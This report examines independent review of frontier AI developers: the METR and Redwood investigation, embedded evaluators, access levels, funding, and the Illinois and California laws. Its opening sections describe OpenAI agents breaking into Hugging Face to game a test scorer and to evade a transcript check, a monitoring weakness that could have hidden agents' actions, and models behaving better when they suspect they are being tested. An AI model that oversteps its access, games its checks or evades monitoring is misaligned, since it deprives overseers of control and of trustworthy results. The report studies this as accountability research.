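Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents had broken into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, and not to steal the answers, as was first thought. The test's creators estimated that 30% to 40% of the target programs were impossible to break into in the required way, which led agents with those tasks to look for ways to cheat. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the answer that would earn a pass. But they expected the scorer to also read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained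 the answer improperly, so they attacked Hugging Face to learn how to evade that check. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never set one up.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and wrong. They joined because they expected the group's research to be useful and were generally inclined to help other agents. The team searched the transcripts for agents that had tried to warn a human and found none, though between three and six had briefly considered it.

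This account of the agents' reasoning is the investigation's main contribution. OpenAI's own *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published the same day, 26 August, also covers events before and after the attack. It has 37 pages and the outside report has 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's report acknowledges that the outside assessment informed the company's analysis.

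### How far to trust the findings

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), so three people could not have read them in six days. The team used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, for most of the reading. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, with errors that the team sometimes took a while to notice. It left a large amount of data out of one draft chart.

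GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with an innocent-sounding description, and the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk called the AI analysis "very credulous" in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. The team searched the full set of transcripts for twelve particular kinds of behaviour, but had too little time to read much of what three of the searches returned.

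The investigators did not notice the model lying to them but were not confident they would have caught a lie. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reported that Greenblatt had no strong reason to suspect sabotage this time but expects that to change with future models. A model from another company might have been less biased toward the agents, but OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's product read its transcripts.

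The team also could not query the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers could not use it either. The team therefore could not repeat the test under different conditions, such as with only solvable tasks, to see whether the agents would still have cheated. Its conclusions about motive rest largely on what the agents wrote while working, which may not fully show what caused the agents' behaviour.

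OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the terms. The private version contained more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. In return, the investigators could state at the start of the report whether the removals mattered. They wrote that, except where the text noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. OpenAI also commented on emphasis and tone, and the two sides exchanged drafts for more than three weeks.

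METR depends on good relations with developers, and the investigators knew that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next incident. They wrote that this affected their judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though they stood by their conclusions. Their admission is direct evidence that the need for future access can influence even a reviewer that takes no fees.

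A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, a version of the report on the forum LessWrong, argued that no other industry would call such an investigation independent. The commenter wanted reviewers to have the access and editorial freedom of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates air crashes. This criticism of the terms is fair, but the report is better than readers would expect from them. OpenAI twice gave the team more time and more records than it had first promised, and the published findings were unflattering to the company.

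METR took no payment from OpenAI, but the team used about $400,000 of free credits to run OpenAI's models. The credits are less of an inducement than a fee would be, because they paid for this investigation and added nothing to METR's income. But the team depended on OpenAI both for the credits and for raising the limit on its use of the model from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. Without that help, three people could not have covered so much material in the time they had.

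### Working inside the companies

During the same weeks, METR and Redwood tried a closer arrangement at OpenAI. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from each examined the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. They could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, though OpenAI had someone accompany them on site. They found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

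A METR employee had done similar work at Anthropic earlier in the year. The employee spent three weeks attacking some of the company's monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR. In both cases, one or two outsiders needed only about three weeks to find problems that the company had missed. This is good evidence that embedded reviewers are useful to developers.

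Nonprofit reviews are useful to the public only if the reviewers can report what they find. METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report on its monitoring system but had agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the reviewers could not disclose what it had removed. OpenAI told them that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they have not verified this.

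Anthropic agreed to more generous terms in October. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal tools comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on the same risks, except about customer data, legally privileged information and the design of its models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow, predefined categories. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

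Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, partly because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Reuters later reported that Anthropic became more open as the talks went on, in a story carried by CNA as *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

METR is so far the only reviewer with these rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers of access. It is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. This arrangement falls short of Anthropic's own standard, because the company's announcement lists freedom to publish as one of four conditions for evaluating frontier models, along with expertise, independence and sufficient access. Anthropic has also said it will consider giving SecureBio more access after the review,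 which gives SecureBio a reason not to displease the company.

In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside reviewers access like an employee's. On 16 November the company signed agreements with four organisations, of which only METR and Transluce are nonprofits:

- Apollo Research is to place six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will study whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
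- METR is to look for dangerous behaviour that OpenAI's own tests missed, and to check whether OpenAI's systems can recognise such behaviour. It can decide what to investigate in the first assessment, but in mid-November the two sides were still discussing the scope of the second, as Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reported.
- Transluce is to judge whether OpenAI's safety tests after training are good enough. In 2027 it also plans to study how OpenAI uses the results to decide whether a model is ready for release.
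- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, is to help monitor training. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish findings, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

Apollo has published the most detail about its terms, so its agreement is the easiest to compare with METR's at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
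|---|---|---|
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Relevant code, training data, test results and unfinished models |
| Scope | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Four agreed claims, for agreed models and periods |
| Right to publish | Yes, with no veto | Yes, in two reports |
| Redaction | Narrow categories defined in advance; METR may criticise removals | Confidential information, including supporting evidence; Apollo may explain the effect |
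| Delay | None reported | OpenAI may request one |
| Payment | None, under METR's policy | Not reported |

OpenAI can request a delay, according to its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It can also withhold information from Apollo for technical or security reasons or to protect intellectual property. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. But Apollo may find it hard to tell why OpenAI has withheld information that Apollo has never seen.

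The interview rules are a more serious restriction. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can talk to, though Apollo can suggest names. If an employee told Apollo that colleagues had skipped a safety test, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions. The rule keeps Apollo from publishing one person's mistake as fact. It also gives OpenAI some control over what may be the best source of unwelcome news, and OpenAI's employees will know that. A month earlier, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews.

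Apollo's narrow scope lets it reach a definite verdict, because each of the four claims it reviews could turn out to be false. The claims are that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' controls, that demanding tests do not provoke them to do so, that they have not tried it in internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal any attempt. A reviewer with a broader assignment might discover a problem that nobody had thought to include, but might also end with a vague statement about the company's overall safety.

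The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements because OpenAI had signed them voluntarily, but argued that they fell short of Altman's promise. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) went further, objecting that OpenAI would have the final say on much of what the reviewers investigate. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, so the magazine is not neutral, but the published terms support most of its criticism. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's work would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed.

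### What the reviews changed

The clearest practical results are the security flaws that METR and Redwood found, assuming OpenAI has fixed them as it says. The Hugging Face investigation also corrected the public account of the agents' motive. This matters for prevention because a company that thought its agents were seeking the answers might just lock the answers away, which would not have stopped agents that were trying to learn about the scorer.

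The terms of review have also improved. In the summer, METR and Redwood could not disclose what OpenAI had removed from their summary of the monitoring review. In November, Apollo won the right to explain how removals affect its conclusions. OpenAI linked the new agreements to its commitments under the voluntary White House accord, so political pressure probably contributed, as did the reviewers' bargaining.

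It is harder to show that the reviews made the companies act more safely. OpenAI slowed some of its research and strengthened its monitoring after the attack on Hugging Face, but it might have done so without an outside report. METR and Redwood had no authority to assess those changes. OpenAI hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check its main findings and suggest improvements, but they worked for the company and did not report to the public. None of the published terms lets a reviewer delay a model's release or require a repair.

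Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. METR's staff have similar access, but unlike bank examiners, they have no legal right to stay. OpenAI likewise could have declined to invite anyone after the Hugging Face attack, or ended the investigation after the first two days. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic member of Congress, told The Indian Express that he could not be sure the incident was unprecedented, because companies report such incidents voluntarily.

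Consent also affects which companies the public learns about. A developer that expects a bad review has the least reason to invite one, so the reviews published so far may make the industry look safer than it is.

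## What limits today's reviewers: access, methods, money and staff

### How much a reviewer gets to see

A developer that invites reviewers may still show them too little to support a firm conclusion. Brundage and colleagues define their four AI Assurance Levels largely by what the company shares, because a reviewer who sees more can rule out more ways a good result could be misleading, whether through honest error or deception.

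| Level | What the reviewer can use | Duration | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (limited) | Several versions of the model, with safety filters on or off, and its written reasoning; a few internal documents | A few weeks | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2 (moderate) | Versions with safeguards removed, samples of logs, computing records, past incidents and records of decisions; interviews across departments | Months | $1 million or more |
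| 3 (high) | The inner workings of every model, continuous automated monitoring, and authority to examine anything and interview all relevant staff | Years | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 (very high) | Tamper-evident records, inspection of training data and hardware, surprise visits, and several separately chosen teams | Continuous | Several million dollars a year |

The costs are loose estimates, which the paper gives "with very high uncertainty".

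Suppose that Larkspur, the imaginary developer, ran its biology test ten times and reported only the lowest score. It also secretly trained a second, more dangerous model. A Level 1 reviewer would test the declared model, and might find it dangerous, but would take Larkspur's word for how it got its own score. A Level 2 reviewer would rerun some of Larkspur's tests and read samples of its logs. This reviewer would have a fair chance of noticing the nine missing results, but would probably still miss the second model. A Level 3 reviewer would compare the computing power Larkspur had used with the training it had declared, and would find a gap. Only a Level 4 reviewer would consider that Larkspur might have falsified the computing records too.

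A reviewer can miss models that matter even when the developer is not trying to deceive anyone. Developers usually have many models in use at once, including research models and versions adapted for particular customers, and a reviewer may examine only the best known. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, so a review limited to OpenAI's public models would have missed that model.

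In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that the best reviews had reached only Level 1. They expected Level 2 to become practical by the middle of the year and thought Levels 3 and 4 might follow in 2027 if companies and funders invested heavily. METR's placement inside Anthropic, which began in October, has several features of Level 2, including access to internal records and conversations with staff.

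Giving reviewers more access has not always given the public more evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026, estimates how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can see how much is missing. They still have to trust METR's interpretation of the missing evidence, much of which METR acknowledges could be read in more than one way.

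Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators, while the public gets a summary that the auditor has confirmed is fair. An arbitrator would settle disputes over what to remove. This would be cheap compared with the review, but it would help only if the regulator had staff who could understand the full report.

Reviewers are also short of time. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, five business days to test its Astra model before release. SecureBio narrowed its plans to fit but got only four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). AEF-1, a voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators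 often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

According to the AI Security Institute's summary, France's national institute for AI evaluation advises evaluators with limited time or access to start by asking which results would affect a decision. This is sensible, but a reviewer who follows it strictly will find few surprises. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wants the law to require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be, because companies can otherwise "almost dictate terms". If a law had guaranteed reviewers 20 business days with the finished model, a release like Astra's would have come about three weeks later. That delay would matter a lot to developers racing one another, but it is short compared with the months that a Level 2 review takes.

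Employees hold some of the most useful information for reviewers. In October OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its sensitive-information policies. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account. Whoever is right, employees who have read about the case may well say less in interviews. A protected channel to reviewers, which Brundage and colleagues recommend, would reduce the fear, but companies would have to accept that some confidential material would reach outsiders without their permission.

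Developers have good reason to worry about leaks. Thieves have stolen AI research from at least two frontier companies, and a small reviewer that works for several developers would be an attractive target. METR (2026) disclosed two notable attempts by outsiders to break into its systems earlier in the year. In one, in March, the attackers stole a digital key for running public AI models. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information in either case.

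One technical remedy is a sealed computing environment, in which the reviewer cannot copy the model and the developer cannot see the test questions. Anthropic and the AI Security Institute have tried such software, made by the nonprofit OpenMined, but only on small systems not in commercial use. For now, the practical choice is for reviewers to work on the company's premises or on computers it issues. This protects secrets well, but it could let the company see what reviewers examine.

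### Why a clean test proves little

A test can show that a model is able to give working instructions for a weapon, but the model's failure to do so in a test doesn't prove that it can't, because the tester may have asked badly, stopped too early or given it the wrong tools.

Rare behaviour is especially easy to miss. Suppose a model does something dangerous at random once in every 10,000 uses. A reviewer who runs 1,000 tests has a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and would need about 30,000 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. If customers used the model a million times a day, the behaviour would occur about 100 times a day.

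This calculation understates the difficulty of real testing because it assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has warned that models are becoming so aware of their situation that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in situations where they believe nobody is watching. If a model behaves well whenever it suspects a test, 30,000 clean results provide little more evidence than 1,000 about how it behaves the rest of the time. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had thought hard about how OpenAI would score them and tried to evade a check that apparently did not exist.

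Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR there was "pretty strong evidence" that current models do not cheat on tasks in pursuit of a long-term goal beyond the task. This makes it less likely that a model would try to fool every reviewer over a long period. But Mallen also said it was very difficult to learn much from tests about how a model behaves in other settings. Even without a long-term plan, a model could behave better when it thinks someone is checking.

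An evaluation result also depends on the system around the model. NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, treats a result as a fact about one system tested in one way. Besides the model, that system includes its instructions, settings, safeguards, tools and scaffolding (software that lets it work through a task in many steps). A model that cannot plan an experiment unaided might be able to with a search engine and a program that checks its work.

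Developers often change parts of their systems, such as tools and filters. According to Brundage and colleagues, switching on one new tool or slightly relaxing a filter can materially change how easily people can misuse a system. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* says that the same input can also produce different answers by chance, so one successful run verifies very little. Reviewers therefore have to repeat their tests, and do so again after an update.

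Tests can also become too easy. METR's best-known measure is the length of software task that a model can complete, based on the time a human programmer would need. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, could handle tasks of about 12 hours, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). To locate a model's limit, METR needs both tasks the model can do and tasks it can't, and Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest in the set.

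The uncertainty was therefore greatest at the upper end of the range, which matters most for safety because a developer that wants to show a model is too weak to be dangerous needs a convincing upper limit on its abilities. Later models are more capable, so the problem has probably grown wherever testers have not found harder tasks.

Even a precise measurement would leave open how much risk is acceptable. Brundage and colleagues find no universally accepted set of auditing criteria that is detailed enough for frontier AI, and no consensus on how large a change in a model should trigger a new review. Published guidance mostly covers how to run and report tests:

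- The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), produced with an international network of government institutes, gives advice on carrying out automated tests. It leaves out the interpretation of results, and does not deal specifically with agents or with attempts to defeat safeguards.
- McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out what a developer should disclose about its chemical and biological tests, including how the results affected its decisions.

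Two reviewers could follow both documents, get the same score and still disagree about whether the developer should release the model. Unlike a compliance auditor, an adequacy assessor cannot settle the disagreement by applying the developer's own threshold.

Some of these problems have cheap partial remedies. SecureBio keeps one set of questions secret and compares a model's results on them with its results on the others. It also puts distinctive strings of text in its tests to check whether the tests have leaked, and gives developers only summary scores. These measures make it harder to prepare a model for the tests, but they do not stop the model from recognising that it is being tested.

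A better remedy for that problem is to watch models doing real work, because a model would then have to behave well all the time to look good to reviewers. This is part of the continuous monitoring at Level 3, so it would cost several million dollars a year for each company. It would also raise privacy problems, because much of the evidence would be customers' data, which Anthropic's staff are not allowed to discuss with METR.

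To deal with frequent updates, Brundage and colleagues propose that an auditor's approval should lapse automatically when something important changes, so that a company couldn't advertise an approval that no longer applied. If the rule were strict, a frequently updated model could lack valid approval for much of the year. Loosening it would let many small changes add up while the approval stayed valid.

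Reviewers cannot decide alone how much risk is acceptable, because the answer depends partly on whose safety people are willing to trade for what benefits. Fathom, like Hadfield and Clark, would leave that decision to government. Voters could then remove the people who make it, but officials would have to state how much catastrophic risk they would tolerate, and few would want to do so.

### Who pays

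Few people defend having developers pay their reviewers as a permanent arrangement, and some developers don't defend it either. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it would pay the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside the company. It said it was paying directly because the work was urgent, and that in the long term the money should come from "pooled or government sources". SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of its assessments and takes no money from others. It discloses which companies pay, and never accepts payment that depends on the result.

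Other industries try to limit auditors' financial dependence on any one client by capping the share of fees that client can provide, often at 10% or 15%. Such a cap would be hard to apply to frontier AI. A reviewer that earned all its income from equal fees paid by frontier developers would need at least seven such clients to stay below 15%. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the cap may have to be higher, or that reviewers could earn part of their income from work outside frontier AI. They also want progress by the end of 2026 on alternatives to having developers pay their reviewers.

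Free credits are a milder form of support. METR took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, but it has disclosed that its free use of companies' models and its work on unreleased ones encourage "a cordial relationship with AI companies". Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors were "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers so that the developers would keep working with them, CalMatters reported.

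The testimony is useful because METR has already given up the fee, which is the obvious temptation. A donor could also replace the credits, since a well-funded nonprofit could afford even the $400,000 worth that the Hugging Face investigation used. But nobody can buy access to an unreleased model if the company won't sell it, so the soft pressure would remain until reviewers had a legal right to access.

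Philanthropic donors pay for most of METR's work and have recently become much more generous. In August METR announced that donors had committed about $71 million over the previous six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024, according to CNBC. The two figures are not directly comparable, because donors may take several years to pay what they have committed. Less than a year earlier, METR had told donors in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that each of its three main programmes could make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026.

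*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) called philanthropic support unpredictable and insufficient. It no longer looks insufficient for METR, at least, but it is still unpredictable, because funding that can multiply in months can shrink as quickly. A government could not safely base a legal duty on it.

Koivula and Tlaie propose paying reviewers from a pooled fund. Each leading developer would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million at the spending levels of the time. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, which would choose and pay the reviewers so that developers could not pick lenient ones. Reviewers who worked with only one company would rotate after a set period.

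Anthropic and Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists both support pooled funding, according to Jefferson Public Radio. The weak point of Koivula and Tlaie's version is that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would bring together the founding members and provide the initial funding. Unless contributions were compulsory, a developer that disliked the reviews it received could stop paying. A levy set by law would solve that problem but would involve a political fight.

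The amounts look adequate. Five developers paying $10 million each would raise $50 million a year. If a Level 3 review cost, say, $5 million a year, reviewing all five would use half the fund. Even if the cost estimates are far too low, the fund would still cover a good deal of work. The expense would also be small for the developers, at one dollar in every 2,000 they invest.

### Rules for independence

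Reviewers have started to write down the terms they think they should work under. In a September letter, more than 200 researchers and evaluators called for several outside groups to have equal access. They also urged companies to rely on evaluators who keep full editorial control and who disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. The signatories included a former OpenAI whistleblower and the head of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI.

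The letter also argues that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture would not meet this standard because it and Anthropic have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. NPR found that neither company's press release about the evaluation work addressed the possible conflict. METR has no such business with Anthropic, but it lacks full editorial control because Anthropic can remove most of its best evidence.

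AEF-1 is more detailed than the letter, and several evaluators have already adopted it. As SecureBio applies the standard, an evaluator must choose its own methods, control its own analysis, and report which versions of the model it could use and whether its access was too limited. Developers may ask the evaluator to remove confidential information but not to hide a poor result, and the evaluator must state whether any removals affect the conclusions.

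The AEF-1 standard has so far mainly led evaluators to disclose the limits on their reviews. In a statement made under AEF-1, SecureBio reported that it had only four days with Astra, so readers know to treat its findings with caution. But the standard binds the evaluators that adopt it, not the developers, who hold most of the power. SecureBio still accepted the four days, and it needs Anthropic's approval to publish its current review. An evaluator that insisted on every term might lose the work to a less demanding competitor. Evaluators could safely insist only if developers made the same promises or a law made the terms compulsory.

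### Too few people

METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, while the leading developers it reviews employ thousands. Vals AI, a for-profit evaluator that tests how models perform in particular industries, has about 30. The AI Security Institute is larger, with more than 100 technical staff, but it is part of the British government. Andrew Freedman of Fathom estimates that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide.

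METR has assigned six people to Anthropic, about one in eight of its staff. Assigning six to each of the four companies in its early 2026 risk assessment (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) would take about half its staff and leave far fewer people to develop new tests.

METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said that it was struggling to hire enough researchers despite its new funding, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* A few months earlier, METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) had described strong interest from candidates and several excellent hires. Both accounts may be true, since demand for METR's work rose sharply over the summer.

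Developers compete with reviewers for the same people and can usually pay more. Nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, according to *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026). The competition now extends to outside critics and policy experts. According to *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* (Hashim, 2026), median pay for American professors of philosophy, political science and economics is between $80,000 and $124,000, and an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much. Dean Ball, whose plan for licensed private reviewers would have barred recent industry employees from their boards, announced in June that he was joining OpenAI.

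The field is small, so reviewers and developers know each other. METR works from a research centre that also hosts some AI companies' employees, and it has disclosed that some people on one of its assessments had close personal relationships with company staff. It has since adopted a policy of weighing possible bias against the skills a project needs. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British consultancy that assesses safety-critical systems, told NPR that reviewers need expertise and that this will probably mean "their careers have crossed" with those of the people they review.

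Many experts own shares in AI companies, often in private ones whose shares are hard to sell quickly. Barring all of them from reviews could leave too few reviewers. Brundage and colleagues would bar only the lead auditor from holding shares in the company under review and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. Where a long waiting period would exclude too many people, they would let someone who had recently left a developer work on a narrow technical question under a lead auditor with no such ties. This keeps scarce knowledge available, but the lead auditor must know enough to notice when a specialist is too lenient toward a former employer.

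The quickest way to add people is to combine organisations. A large accounting or consulting firm could supply staff and auditing experience, and a specialist such as METR or SecureBio could design the tests. But large firms tend to have other business with developers, as Accenture does. A firm might have to give up profitable consulting to qualify, and some would rather keep it.

AI can also do some of the work, and Brundage and colleagues expect automation to lower costs. But GPT-5.6 Sol's errors in the Hugging Face investigation showed that AI saves reading time while adding more checking, and the people who can do that checking are in short supply.

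## Laws already passed: Illinois, California, Virginia and the European Union

California nearly required outside audits of AI developers in 2024. The Legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models that took an enormous amount of computation and more than $100 million to train. From 2026, their developers would have had to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they met the bill's safety requirements. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. The R Street Institute's *California's AI contradiction* quotes his complaint that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of AI systems.

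Two years later, Illinois adopted an audit clause very similar to the bill's. After the alarming incidents of summer 2026, Newsom revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

### Illinois: a yearly compliance audit

California, New York and Illinois all regulate large frontier developers, but only Illinois requires them to hire an outside auditor (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). California and New York ask developers only to describe how they use outside reviewers (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

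Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in July 2026. Some of its duties begin in January 2027, and the audits begin on January 1, 2028. The audits apply to a company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. A company that reaches those thresholds later has 90 days to comply. The law sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so the first reports may not appear until late 2028 or later.

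A developer that trained a model as capable as those covered, but with less computation than the computing threshold, would escape the audit, however dangerous the model was.

The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10 of the law, which requires the developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer recognises dangerous abilities and how it manages risks from models it uses in-house. But the developer decides most of the content. For example, the law requires it to define thresholds for dangerous abilities but lets it choose where to set them.

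Larkspur, the imaginary developer with the biology test, would probably pass the audit, because the Illinois law does not require the auditor to judge whether 60% is a sensible danger threshold. The law firm Cooley describes AI audits as a way to verify the "actual effectiveness" of a company's safety measures, but that is closer to an adequacy assessment than to what Illinois requires.

Section 10 could take an auditor further, because it also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Suppose Larkspur published its 54% score as proof that the model knew too little biology to be dangerous, without mentioning that it had marked 40 refusals as wrong answers. An auditor could reasonably call that misleading. Larkspur could reply that it made the statement in good faith and that the statement was reasonable at the time, which is a defence under the law.

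The audit is also limited to compliance with "this Section" of the law, although Latham & Watkins and Cooley both describe it as covering the whole law. The duty to report serious incidents within 72 hours and the ban on punishing whistleblowers are in other sections. An auditor would therefore not have to check whether a developer had reported an incident on time, although the framework must explain how the developer responds to incidents.

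#### Who the auditor is

The developer chooses the auditor and may pay it. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts on the safety of frontier models, so a large accounting firm could qualify by hiring specialists. The state keeps no list of approved auditors, so at first the developer judges whether its auditor is good enough.

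The law does not define "financial interest". Shares would clearly count, but it is less clear whether the term covers a joint business like the one between Anthropic and Accenture, or the free credits that METR receives. Nothing in the law makes a developer change its auditor after a certain number of years, limits how much of an auditor's income can come from one client, or imposes a waiting period on people who move between developers and auditors.

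Under this arrangement, Harrow, Larkspur's imaginary reviewer, did better by hiding the danger. Banning fees that depend on the result prevents a crude bribe, but Harrow would still want next year's contract. The Act also contains no penalty for an auditor that hides a danger, because its fines apply only to developers. Such an auditor would risk its reputation and perhaps an ordinary lawsuit.

Finding a qualified auditor may be hard. Latham & Watkins warn that financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or sufficient independence. They advise developers to start looking now.

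#### What the auditor sees and what the public sees

The law's most valuable provision for reviewers gives the auditor a right to see all materials "reasonably necessary" for its work, including unredacted versions of anything the developer has published in redacted form. No reviewer of a frontier developer has had such a right under the private agreements so far, because the company could always decline the review.

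The developer can still make the audit harder by forbidding the auditor to take notes or copies and requiring it to read everything on company premises. The law does not mention interviews with staff or tests on the model itself, and it appoints nobody to settle disputes about what is reasonably necessary. A developer that withheld important records might be breaking its duty to have a proper audit, but the attorney general would have to persuade a court of that.

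Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The report must name the people who did the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest and describe the information they reviewed. The developer may remove trade secrets and anything that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must say what sort of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the protected information.

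The attorney general and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which administers the law, can ask for the report, but the developer may make the same redactions in their copy. If officials suspected that a developer had disguised an embarrassing finding as a trade secret, they would need another legal route to the full text, such as a lawsuit. The developer can bind the auditor to confidentiality, and the law gives the auditor no right to object publicly to a redaction. METR negotiated that right with Anthropic in a voluntary agreement.

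#### What happens after a bad report

A developer that fails to follow its own framework or to have the audit faces a fine of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Even for the smallest company the law covers, $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue. Only the attorney general can sue, and the law does not let any official block a model's release because of an audit.

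The audit report may hurt a developer more than the fine. Cooley warns that an audit could show regulators a developer's weaknesses, and that its findings could become evidence in investigations or lawsuits. That risk should make developers take the audit seriously, but it also gives them another reason to prefer a lenient auditor.

A developer can avoid the Illinois audit by following an equivalent federal rule that the state agency has designated. The federal rule must require outside audits that are about as strict as the state's or stricter, and those audits must cover incident reporting, which the state's audit leaves out. The White House accord of September 2026 would not qualify because it is voluntary.

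### California: rules for reviewers, but no duty on developers

The two California laws Newsom signed on September 9, 2026 regulate reviewers but do not require any developer to hire one.

SB 813 tells a state body, the Government Operations Agency, to decide which AI auditors deserve the title of independent verification organization. The agency must consider at least four things:

- whether the applicant can assess the risks of an AI system and explain its methods;
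- whether it has enough technical experts;
- how it finds and manages conflicts of interest;
- whether it is independent of the companies it assesses, with no operational or management dependence on them.

The applicant must also submit the tests and methods it proposes to use. These criteria concern the organisation's competence and independence, but they do not set a level of safety that AI models must meet. An early version of SB 813 came closer to setting a required outcome, which Hadfield and Clark recommend. According to the Legislature's digests of successive drafts, that version would have required each reviewer to present a plan that ensured "acceptable mitigation of risk" from the models it certified, and would have let the reviewer withdraw a certificate.

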